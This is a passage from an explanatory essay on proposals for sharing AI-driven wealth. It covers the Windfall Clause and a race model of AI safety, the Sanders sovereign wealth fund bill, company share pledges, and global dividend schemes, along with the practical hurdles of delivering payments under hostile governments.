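The $3 trillion company would give away about 12% of its profit, above the 10% guide, and a more profitable company would give a larger share. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been an absurd salary for the head of a small company, but nobody in 2005 could have known they would be worth that much.

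*The Windfall Clause* also estimates what the commitment would cost a company. Suppose that in 2019 a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. If money loses 10% of its present value for each year of delay, those payments together are worth about $65 billion in 2019, and a 1% chance of owing them costs about $650 million. That is a large but not outlandish sum, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

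The defence weakens as a windfall gets closer. If the chance is one in ten and the payments begin in ten years, the same calculation gives about $170 billion, and directors would struggle to show that goodwill was worth that much. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because they expected companies to become less willing to sign once they had a clear prospect of a windfall. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic may have more freedom now, because both are public benefit corporations, which have to pursue a social good as well as profit.

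Shareholders who objected would probably have to sue within three years of the signing. After that, a court would be reluctant to cancel the contract at the expense of a distributor that had done nothing wrong. The researchers also looked at China, where company law tells firms to "bear social responsibilities", but stressed that none of them was an expert on it.

### When companies gain by joining

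*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives companies a stronger reason than goodwill to sign away a fifth of any profit above $1.2 trillion, which is that the clause could make them less likely to cause a disaster while competing to develop AI. The paper starts from a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a capability, meaning how fast it could develop the technology if it took no precautions. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that no disaster follows if it wins. Safety slows it down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

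Companies also differ in how much they mind losing. Their *enmity*, *e*, is how bad a rival's victory would be for them compared with a disaster, so at 0.5 it would be half as bad. When all the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is

*s* = *d* / *e*

where *d* is the leader's head start in capability, and safety cannot go above 1. With a head start of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The leader would like to be more careful, but then the runner-up could cut corners and overtake.

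Now suppose that the winner has to donate a share *p* of the prize. Let *g* measure how much a company dislikes seeing the money go to good causes, on the same scale, where 1 is as bad as a disaster. Winning and losing become more alike, and enmity falls to

*e* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* × *g*)

If *g* is 0.4 and the companies pledge five-sevenths of the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The leader can then take full safety precautions, which removes the risk of disaster. Before the pledge, the leader could expect 0.4 of the full value of winning, because it had a 60% chance of getting nothing. Now it can expect 0.71, partly from the money it keeps and partly from the good that the donations do. The other companies also gain, since they get some benefit from the donations and no longer face the risk of disaster.

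If the companies sign before they know who is ahead, they have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee full safety. In the researchers' standard example, with two companies and a moderately dangerous race, signing is still worthwhile if *g* is 0.4 or less, because without the clause there is about a 23% chance that nobody gets anything. The danger and the advantage of signing both grow as more companies join the race or as their capabilities get closer.

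The result holds only if every competitor signs, because Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only then. This stops a company from staying out while others make the race safer, but it also means that a single refusal, perhaps from a company in another country, would keep the clause from taking effect. A leader whose lead is already large enough for full safety has no reason to sign. The model also has only one winner.

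The rates proposed in 2020 are also too low to make much difference in this model. If the companies in the example pledged 12% of the prize, as the $3 trillion company would, the chance of disaster would fall only from 60% to about 57%. The clause would have to take most of the windfall before it did much for safety, and persuading companies to accept that would be far harder.

### Hidden profits and broken promises

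A company could sign the clause and then try never to report a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues answer several versions of this trick. If a company moved its profits to a subsidiary, the clause could count the whole group's profits. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. Paying the money to shareholders first would be illegal, because companies can pay dividends only out of what remains after their debts.

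Reinvestment is a more serious problem. A company that spends all its revenue on training the next model reports no profit and owes nothing, even as its share of the economy grows. *The Windfall Clause* aims not to penalize sensible reinvestment and leaves the accounting rules for later. One alternative it suggests is to base payments on the company's stock market value, which managers could not push down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

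A company could also refuse to pay. Any company that owed large sums under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend the distributor in court, or bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing a country with strong courts, giving the distributor part-ownership of the company and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees. The distributor might also get to use the company's AI if that AI would otherwise give the company an advantage in court. They accept that no contract can guarantee the law will still bind such a company.

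Bova and colleagues are more optimistic. They find that companies would usually still prefer the clause to no clause after learning who was ahead, and so would have little reason to leave. But this finding applies only to companies that are still racing, for whom leaving would bring back the risk of disaster. The payments fall due after a company has won and no disaster has followed, when keeping the promise is very expensive and no longer makes the company safer.

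### Sharing before the windfall

*Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, objects to the scheme's timing. Huang is a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the clause originated. They argue that by the time anyone needs the money, the people who control AI may be strong enough to avoid paying, and everyone else too weak to make them. Employers who no longer need workers have less reason to compromise with them, and governments that no longer depend on people's taxes have less reason to listen to them. A monthly payment would not restore the influence people had lost.

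They prefer *predistribution*, which means giving people skills and a share of productive property early, so that extreme inequality does not arise. Their main precedent is the American GI Bill of 1944, which gave war veterans access to education, housing and business loans. For AI, they suggest a guaranteed allocation of computing power for every citizen, lower prices in poorer countries and national funds that own shares in AI companies. A trucking company that wanted permission to run driverless lorries could hand over some of its shares so that the drivers it was replacing owned part of the business.

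The clause meets some of this criticism, because companies would sign it before they became so powerful. But the $3 trillion company would still keep 88% of its profit before tax and all its control over the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a fund closer to predistribution, which would acquire shares in AI companies and give people both dividends and votes. They thought buying enough shares would be extremely expensive, boards would resist, and a company would object more to an obligation that started at once. The clause costs companies little to sign because the payments are unlikely and far away, and for the same reason it does nothing about the power they gain in the meantime.

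Predistribution is much harder to arrange across borders. The United States passed the GI Bill for its own veterans, but no government could do the same for the world. Huang and Manning would rely on international funds and partnerships to pay for electricity, internet connections and computing power in poorer countries, and they concede that countries would compete for the same scarce chips. In Karvia, the general would probably control the power stations and data centres that such a fund paid for.

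### What companies have promised instead

In the 2019 talk, O'Keefe reported pitching the clause informally in a few places, to generally positive reactions. OpenAI had the nearest thing to it in practice. That year it had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it became a public benefit corporation in 2025. By 2023, according to Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*, two of the six researchers had gone to work for OpenAI and one for Google DeepMind, companies they had hoped would sign.

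Companies now tend to promise shares. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would receive another 2%, at the board's discretion, for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has not yet disclosed. Counting earlier commitments, about 20% of its shares would go to public purposes. O'Keefe and colleagues had listed payment in shares and payment linked to market value among the variations on the clause. Shares have value before any windfall arrives, and a company cannot shrink the gift by reinvesting its profits.

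But the additional shares depend on the board, and the company would own the fund. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf describes the announcement as more a plan to act later than an action now. Anthropic said it would publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months. In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest across many companies and pay the returns directly to people.

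A company that chooses the managers is in effect choosing for the world. Vox argues that this would give too much power to an unaccountable group too close to the source of the money, and would instead pay a monthly income to as many individuals as possible, starting in the poorest countries with working payment systems. The company would still have to work with each country's government and rely on audits to check where the money went. Audits might catch a dishonest ministry in a country with independent courts, but would be unlikely to stop the general.

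O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax passed by a democratic legislature is often more legitimate than private giving, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. They worry that a country would spend nearly all the money from a national tax on its own people. Vox estimates that at most 1% of an American surtax on AI profits would reach poor people abroad.

One precedent O'Keefe and colleagues cite is a failed donation by Union Minière, a Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo for the atomic bomb. The company earned so much that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The Congolese had no vote on the offer, which the governor turned down because accepting it would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

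## The Sanders bill for an American fund

A company can refuse to sign a pledge, or sign and choose who benefits, but Congress can tax it without its consent. On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would require the largest AI companies to hand half their shares to a public wealth fund. The fund would help pay for cheques and public services and would vote its shares, so the bill would share both the companies' wealth and power over them, but only among Americans.

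### How the levy works

The bill requires each company it covers to issue new shares until the Treasury holds half of every class, so a company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000. Existing investors keep all their shares, but someone who owned 100 of the first 1,000 would then own 5% of the company instead of 10%, and those shares would probably be worth about half as much. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, calls the levy a "one-time 50% tax" on the stock of the biggest AI companies. That could be read as requiring only 500 new shares, which would give the government a third of the total. The Center Square, a news service that interviewed several critics, describes the levy as a 50% ownership stake for the federal government, which matches the bill's text.

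The term "one-time" is misleading because whenever the company issues shares later, including to its own staff, it must issue the same number to the Treasury. If it raises $10 billion by selling new shares, the company is worth $10 billion more. The Treasury still owns half, so the public stake grows by $5 billion without the government paying anything. If the new investors paid a fair price, the other private owners bear the $5 billion loss.

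This second part of the levy could matter a great deal because AI companies raise money often. In November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026). Under the bill, about $5.5 billion of that would in effect have gone to the Treasury. A company could avoid the charge by borrowing, since a loan creates no shares. But it would then have more debt in any downturn, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue it.

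The levy covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robots or large AI models. It would therefore reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. A company that crossed the threshold would owe half its shares, so a start-up near it would have a good reason to stop growing or to sell itself. The definition does not mention nationality, but Sanders describes the targets as companies in the United States, and Congress would struggle to make a Chinese company issue shares to the Treasury.

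The bill would give companies that earn money from both AI and other businesses, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, 90 days to split off their AI businesses. The Treasury would take half of the AI part only. No company with other lines of business could hold the separated AI business. If that rule covers minority stakes, Amazon and Microsoft would also have to give up their shares in OpenAI. Ninety days is a very short time to break up companies of this size, and the tax would be due at the deadline even if they had not finished.

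Moving abroad to avoid the levy would also be difficult. Tax law would treat a foreign buyer of an American AI company as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of the buyer, or if its executives stayed in the United States along with a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Companies that do substantial business in their new home country would be exempt from this rule. A company that underpaid the levy would owe enough extra shares to bring the Treasury's stake up to 60%.

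### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would have to choose nominees from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate would confirm the members.

| Seat | Who draws up the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Labour | Senate majority leader |
| AI expertise | Senate majority leader |
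| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Investment management | Speaker of the House |
| Privacy | Speaker of the House |

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls these commissioners bipartisan, but the bill's text requires less than that. For five of the seats, the two leaders, who normally belong to the majority in their chamber, must consult the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee. They don't have to consult anyone about the chair and vice-chair. The stronger safeguard is that no more than four members may belong to the same party. A party that held the presidency and both chambers could still fill four seats with its own members and look for sympathetic independents for the other three.

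Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They could not own shares in an AI company, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or join one for five years afterwards.

The commission would have exactly half the votes, one short of a majority. In practice it would win almost every contest, because many small shareholders never vote, and no proposal that needed a majority could pass if it voted no. The bill would also weaken founders who control their companies through shares with extra votes. The Treasury would take half of every class of shares, so a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

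The commission would use its votes to elect as many representatives as it could to each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Company directors normally have to serve the company's interests, but these representatives could put the five goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. For example, they could vote to delay a profitable model because it had failed a safety test. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

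Ordinary Americans would have no direct vote on the fund's decisions. They could vote for the president and members of Congress, who would choose the commissioners, and the commissioners would vote the shares. People outside the United States would have no influence at any step.

### $1,000 or $40

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations. A 5% return would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If the fund shared that money equally among everyone in the world, each person would get a little over $40 a year.

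Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so paying only them makes each payment more than 20 times larger. This is probably the main reason a national fund is easier to sell to voters than a world fund of the same size. But the $40 payment from a world fund would add about 4% to the income of someone living on $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. The $1,000 payment from a national fund would add 2% to the income of an American earning $50,000.

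The fund could also keep 90% of the money for Americans and give the other 10% to the poorest tenth of humanity. Each American would then receive about $900 instead of $1,000, and each of the 800 million poorest people would get about $44, as much as from an equal split of the whole sum among everyone in the world.

The $1,000 is much less certain than the estimate suggests. Fortune (2026) described it as coming from an expected 5% dividend from the AI companies, but the 5% in the bill is a share of the fund's market value, and a high share price does not produce cash. Companies pay the same dividend on every share, so to send the fund $350 billion, they would have to pay another $350 billion to their private owners, or $700 billion in all. That is more than all AI investment in the United States in 2026, which *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), from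 the Congressional Research Service, puts at close to $600 billion.

The commission could sell shares instead. The bill would not require this, and nothing in the text appears to prohibit it. But each sale would reduce the fund's votes. If the commission sold 5% of its remaining holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Large early payments would therefore make it hard for Americans to keep lasting control of the companies.

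Congress would also have to approve the payments. The bill authorises but does not require it to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on some mixture of direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. A future Congress could legally spend the whole 5% on hospitals, or spend none of it.

Share prices can also fall. Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% of their value between 6 October and 20 November and were still about 36% below their peak at the end of November, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ* (2026). If the whole fund lost 36%, the $1,000 would become about $650. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but families that had come to rely on the $1,000 would receive less.

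### Humanity's knowledge, Americans' money

Sanders justifies the levy with the argument from shared knowledge. According to Thomson Reuters, he told the Senate on 1 June that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity". The bill's findings use the same words, but its section on spending provides for direct payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for everyone in the United States. An American baby could get $1,000, while a Brazilian journalist whose articles helped train a model would get nothing.

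Sanders compares the fund to those that Norway and Alaska built from oil, but the comparison weakens his case for an American fund. Oil lies under a particular territory, so it is fairly easy to say which public owns it, whereas the knowledge in an AI model came from all over the world. If that knowledge is a public resource, as the bill's findings state, then Americans are only a small part of the public that owns it.

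Foreign investors and customers would also help pay for the fund. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owned about 13% of OpenAI in October after investing $64.6 billion. The levy would cut that stake to about 6.5%, with the other half going to the US Treasury. If a Brazilian accounting firm paid an American company for AI agents, part of the profit would go to Americans through the fund, and none would go to the Brazilians whose jobs the agents had replaced.

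The best defence of a national fund starts from Nagel's view that people can demand distributive justice only from their own state. Congress writes the laws that protect AI companies' property, and it writes them for Americans, so it owes Americans a fair share of the resulting wealth, whoever wrote the training data. If supporters adopted this view and dropped the claim about humanity, the bill would be consistent. But they would lose the most popular argument for it, that the companies took something that belonged to everyone.

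There are also practical reasons to make the fund national. Congress can make an American company issue shares whatever its charter says, and no world body has that power. Americans could vote out a Congress that wasted the fund, but no electorate could dismiss the managers of a global one. The government has tax records and ways to pay people. According to the bill, 67 countries already run more than 100 sovereign wealth funds.

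Accountability to American voters also makes the fund unlikely to do much for people in other countries. A senator who proposed cutting every American's payment by $100 to help people in poorer countries would be taking money from people who can vote against her and giving it to people who cannot. A later Congress could amend the law to share the money more widely, but the fund would give 340 million Americans a financial reason to oppose the change.

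Defenders can reply that other countries are free to do the same, and some have started. Patrick Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, notes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are planning AI-focused funds. Britain launched one this year with £500 million (about $675 million) to support British start-ups and make the country less dependent on foreign AI. The American fund would be about 10,000 times larger. Britain has to buy its shares, while the United States could require companies to hand them over, because the most valuable companies are American.

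Most countries are in a worse position than Britain. They have no large AI company to tax and little money to buy shares in a foreign one. Taxing local purchases of AI services would raise the price of a tool their businesses need. These countries are free to set up national funds, but they would have little or nothing to put in them. If every country followed the American example, most of the wealth from AI would stay in the United States and China.

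### Smaller offers

OpenAI proposed its own public wealth fund two months before Sanders's bill. The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI produces. Sanders cites the proposal as support for his bill, but OpenAI's version is voluntary. Companies would donate shares to start the fund, and industry sources expected stakes of 1% to 5%, according to an earlier Fortune report (2026).

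Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders to discuss public ownership, WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* reported. By July Altman was discussing a much smaller stake with the Trump administration, 5% of the company according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), and he suggested that other leading AI companies contribute about the same. At November's valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $62 billion. A 5% yearly return would be about $3 billion, or $9 for each American and less than 40 cents for each person in the world. If every company in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave 5% instead of 50%, each American would receive about $100 a year.

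Anthropic's proposals are harder to classify. It has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, partly to "shape the sector's behavior", so it accepts in principle that such a fund might influence companies as well as collect money from them. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in June that the challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". But the fund that Anthropic announced in October would belong to the company. Anthropic could not use the shares to pay for lobbying or political donations, but would otherwise have wide discretion. Experts told the Associated Press that the company's governance plans leave it a great deal of room to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

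Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, then promised one share of his rocket company SpaceX to every child in America. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) calculated that the gift would cost about $10.7 billion at $146 a share. Musk is worth nearly $1 trillion. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) called such promises a "misdirect" because they do nothing about the lack of regulation. Such promises also leave the donor free to choose the amount, the date and the recipients. Musk chose American children, and Anthropic has not yet said whether its money will go abroad.

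The Trump administration has been acquiring company shares without a wealth fund. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for one, but Schena reports little progress. The government has meanwhile acquired stakes in 41 companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to an analysis by the libertarian Cato Institute cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In June Trump said he would meet AI companies about giving the public a share, though Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for doing it. In late November he said of a stake in Nvidia, "maybe I should do it", as Mint reported. Americans own the existing stakes only through the government, which receives the income and has no rule on how to use it.

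| Version | Size | Who would control the shares | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each covered company | A seven-member public commission | In a Senate committee since June |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Perhaps 1% to 5%, from donations | A public fund; details open | A proposal from April |
| Altman's offer | 5% of OpenAI, and similar stakes from rivals | A government-run fund | Talks in July; no public agreement |
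| Anthropic's own fund | 5% of Anthropic, possibly more later | Anthropic | A public commitment; governance details to follow |
| Trump administration | No figure for AI model companies | The federal government | Trump open to a Nvidia stake; no decision |

BillTrack50's entry for the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows no movement since the day Sanders introduced the bill. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and he will have to introduce it again. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, which should improve the bill's chances of a hearing. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. If anything becomes law soon, it will probably be much closer to Altman's 5% than to Sanders's 50%.

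### The government as part-owner

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a stake in the teams. Such a government might favour the companies it part-owns over their competitors, and might protect their share prices. Under the Sanders bill, a safety law that lowered AI share prices by 10% would cost each American about $100 a year, and the companies could say so in their advertisements. People who now want strict rules might begin to vote against them.

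Sanders could answer that the government already has an interest in AI profits, because it taxes them, and still regulates some of the companies that pay. The commissioners could not own AI shares themselves, and their representatives would have a legal right to put safety ahead of profit. This is a good answer for the commission but a less convincing one for Congress, which writes the safety laws and would also decide how to spend the $350 billion.

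Critics also worry that a president could use the shares to reward friends and punish enemies, and the Trump administration's record gives them some evidence. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and days later announced that the company had agreed to give the government a 10% stake. The bill's lists, fixed terms and limits on removal are meant to prevent this sort of bargaining, but they depend on the courts enforcing them, and the Trump administration has fought similar protections at other agencies. Still, the White House helped to bring back Nvidia's chief executive in November without owning any Nvidia shares. Refusing to create a fund would not keep presidents out of boardrooms, and a commission that had to publish its votes might leave them less room for private deals.

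A government with directors on every company's board could also reduce competition. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that American law bars the same person from being a director of two competing companies. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the representatives have the same goals. The objection is strong if the danger is high prices, but weaker if it is a race in which companies neglect safety. In the model by Bova and colleagues, companies cut corners because each fears losing to the others. An owner with half of every company would gain about as much whichever one won, and so would have a strong reason to slow them all down together. That would be the most useful effect of common ownership, and the bill's ban on coordination might prevent it.

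Investors would see the levy as expropriation, because they bought their shares under one set of rules and Congress would later take half the value without compensation. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or shareholders may challenge the law as unconstitutional. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property but not when it collects a tax, so the ruling would depend heavily on whether judges accepted that a transfer of half a company is a tax. Sanders calls it an excise tax on AI activity, perhaps because the Constitution makes a direct tax on property much harder to impose. Nozick's objection to forced transfers would apply whatever Congress called the levy.

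Many of the owners are not rich. State and local pension funds held between $578 billion and $707 billion of AI-related shares in June, so the levy could cost them up to about $350 billion. Their members would get something back through the bill's fund, which at $7 trillion would hold about $20,000 for every American. A retired teacher whose pension depends heavily on AI shares could still lose more than she gained, particularly if Congress spent the money on something she did not need.

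Critics also told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them overseas. The bill's rules on moving abroad would make it hard for existing companies to leave, but would do little to stop founders from starting new companies in Canada. A charge that takes half of every new investment would give founders a strong reason to consider doing so. A much smaller levy, with no matching charge on new shares, would raise less money but give them much less reason to go.

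The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for another kind of public stake, which they call public AI. Governments would fund AI models developed and run by public institutions, giving people an alternative to the companies' products. Investors would lose nothing, and the state would have no share price to protect. However, public AI would share access rather than income, so an accountant who had lost her job would get a useful tool but no cheque. Keeping up with the leading companies would also be very expensive. But if an American agency published a model openly, an accountant in Brazil could use it, whereas the Sanders bill would give her nothing.

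## A global dividend paid to individuals

The Brazilian accountant would do better if the fund belonged to the whole world. The Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* objects that an American fund helps only the small share of the world's people who hold a US passport. The Trust, a nonprofit research group, wants to design a fund that pays regular dividends to people in every country. Equal Right, which campaigns for a worldwide basic income, proposes something similar. Both would pay individuals, which seems to avoid the problem of dictators. If the Karvian farmer receives $50 on her phone, the general gets neither money nor a vote. But the payment has to reach her through phone networks, banks and officials that he controls.

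### Two plans for a world fund

The Windfall Trust began at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on earth. In late 2024 its researchers were still working on how to govern the fund and calculate the payments. The fullest account of where the money might come from is by Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*. Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Trust, looks at four sources and finds a weakness in each:

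- Companies could sign pledges like the Windfall Clause, but they can shift, hide or reinvest their profits.
- The fund could own shares in AI companies, which are harder to hide. It would have to get them early, before anyone knew whether AI developers, chipmakers, cloud companies or the firms that use AI would earn the most.
- AI providers could require customers that replace much of their workforce to pay into the fund. This works only if rival providers all insist on it.
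- Governments could tax AI profits and pass on part of the money, but they would find it hard to coordinate.

Yelizarova expects governments to become more willing in a crisis, for instance if so many people lost their wages that businesses ran short of customers. Her precedent is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, near the end of the Second World War, where 44 countries still affected by the Great Depression agreed to create the IMF and the World Bank. A fund that governments created this way would probably give votes to governments, as those two institutions do.

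The Trust would pay the poorest communities first and then expand, raising a minimum income for everyone as the fund grew. If a fund paying $500 a year to each of the poorest 800 million people doubled in size, it could double those payments or pay $500 a year to another 800 million people. Yelizarova doesn't choose between these options. The second would reach more people, but the accountant in Brazil, who is poor only by comparison with Americans, might still wait decades for a payment.

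Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* is more specific about raising money. It lists six charges that a Global AI Commons Fund could use separately or together.

| Charge | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Revenue levy | Companies that make AI models, perhaps 10% to 15% of revenue above $1 billion |
| Compute tax | Makers of AI chips and operators of large data centres |
| Data royalty | Companies that train commercial models on public or scraped material |
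| Displacement contribution | Companies whose workforce shrinks sharply relative to their revenue |
| Shares | Leading AI companies, as in the Sanders bill |
| Windfall profit tax | Large firms such as Google and Microsoft, on profit growth that comes from AI |

A company could not avoid the revenue levy by reinvesting its profits, as it could with the Windfall Clause. A company with revenue of $41 billion would owe between $4 billion and $6 billion, even in a year when it made a loss. Equal Right expects the levy to raise tens of billions of dollars a year at first. If it raised $50 billion, an equal split would give everyone in the world about $6 a year, but Equal Right would spend part of the money on retraining and public services.

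The plan would pay people "at state, national or even global level", which leaves open whether the fund should be global. It also does not specify who would run the fund or how the payments would grow. *Climate Justice Without Borders* (Bannister and Garcia, 2023), an earlier Equal Right plan for a climate fund, is much more detailed. It would charge fossil fuel companies $135 for each tonne of carbon dioxide in the fuel they extract and pay every adult and child an equal monthly dividend. The fund would invest 5% of the receipts at first and raise that share by two percentage points a year. If the investments returned 3.62% a year after inflation, roughly what Norway's oil fund has earned, the dividend would rise from $31 a month in the first year to $71 a month in 2050.

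They have to save because the charge is meant to put the companies that pay it out of business, and eventually only the investments would bring in income. Equal Right expects revenue from an AI levy to grow, so an AI fund could pay out more at the start. But if the profits later moved to companies the levy did not cover, a fund that had saved little would have to cut its payments.

Equal Right would also pay rich people. Its *Global Basic Income* argues that they would contribute far more than they received, and that a universal payment is simpler to run and easier to defend politically. The Windfall Trust's order of payment helps the poorest people sooner, but the fund has to identify them.

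### Dividends and vouchers that people have received

The best-known precedent is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and has paid residents a dividend for more than 40 years. Yelizarova puts the usual amount at $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Alaskans own no shares in the fund and have a right to the dividend only under an ordinary state law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, cutting it from more than $2,000 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

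The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American nation in North Carolina, pays its members from casino revenue. Yelizarova reports payments of $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year, which tribal law protects. The Band holds children's payments in trust until they grow up, and often requires them to take a course in managing money first. The entitlement is stronger than Alaska's, but the Band has only about 16,000 members, and it decides who qualifies as a member.

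In the early 1990s Russia gave people property instead of an income, offering nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova blames these sales for the rise of the oligarchs. She thinks Czechoslovakia's voucher scheme did better because the government explained it to the public and the economy was more stable. Even there, most people handed their vouchers to investment funds, and some fund managers stripped the companies of their assets.

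A share in a world fund would carry the same risk if people could sell it. At a 4% return, the right to $50 a year forever is worth about $1,250, but a Karvian farmer with a sick child might sell it for $100. The fund would have to make the shares impossible to sell and refuse to pay anyone who claimed to have bought one.

In all these cases a government paid its own people, in its own territory and under its own laws. They show that regular payments to everyone are possible and that schemes work better when people understand them, but not what happens when an outsider pays people whose rulers object.

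### Four things a payment needs

The closest test of that took place in Venezuela in 2020. The opposition leader Juan Guaidó, whom the United States recognised as president, wanted to pay hospital staff $100 a month for three months from Venezuelan state funds that the United States had frozen. President Nicolás Maduro, who controlled the army and the country, opposed the scheme. *Funds seized in U.S. help Venezuela health workers survive crisis* (Ellsworth and Sequera, 2020) reports that it reached 62,700 people. One hospital security guard received two payments worth nearly 20 times her monthly salary in total.

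The organisers first had to verify each recipient's identity, because they were spending public money and the US Treasury had to approve every name. A world fund would need to do this for billions of people, and governments usually hold the records. The Observer reported that when the American charity GiveDirectly planned cash payments in Uganda in 2020, it relied under its agreement on Kampala's city authority to help it obtain phone numbers and national identity numbers. Bannister and Garcia would not ask for proof of residence, partly so that people in dictatorships and war zones could register, but the fund would still have to stop people registering twice.

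If the fund used the general's records, he could leave out a rebellious province or add people who do not exist. A million invented Karvians would bring him $50 million a year. If the fund compiled its own register, perhaps from fingerprints or face scans, his police would want it.

Recipients also need an account. Guaidó's team used Airtm, an online payment service, but Venezuela's state internet provider blocked it before the payments began, iNFOnews reported. Health workers had to use a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, to reach their money. By December two of the three payments had gone out, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How Helpful Have the AN's Subsidies Been for Venezuelan Physicians?* (2020). The block was therefore a nuisance for hospital staff who could get online, but a farmer without a smartphone would find it much harder to get around.

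Belarus targeted recipients' bank accounts. In November 2020, after months of protest against a disputed election, investigators announced that they had seized money sent to finance the protests. TASS's *Belarusian authorities arrest funds transferred to finance protests* reports that they named as a suspect a founder of BY_help, a fund that supported people punished for protesting. A bank manager quoted in Belsat's *Criminal case opened against co-founder of initiative helping persecuted protesters* said that banks had to block any sum from particular senders. Banks froze the amount each person had received, even if the person had already spent it. *Instead of payments, we decided to help with finding employment* describes how accounts went into overdraft and some recipients' pensions went towards the debt. BY_help later said that most people had got their money back, but people might reasonably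 refuse a payment that could put their pension at risk.

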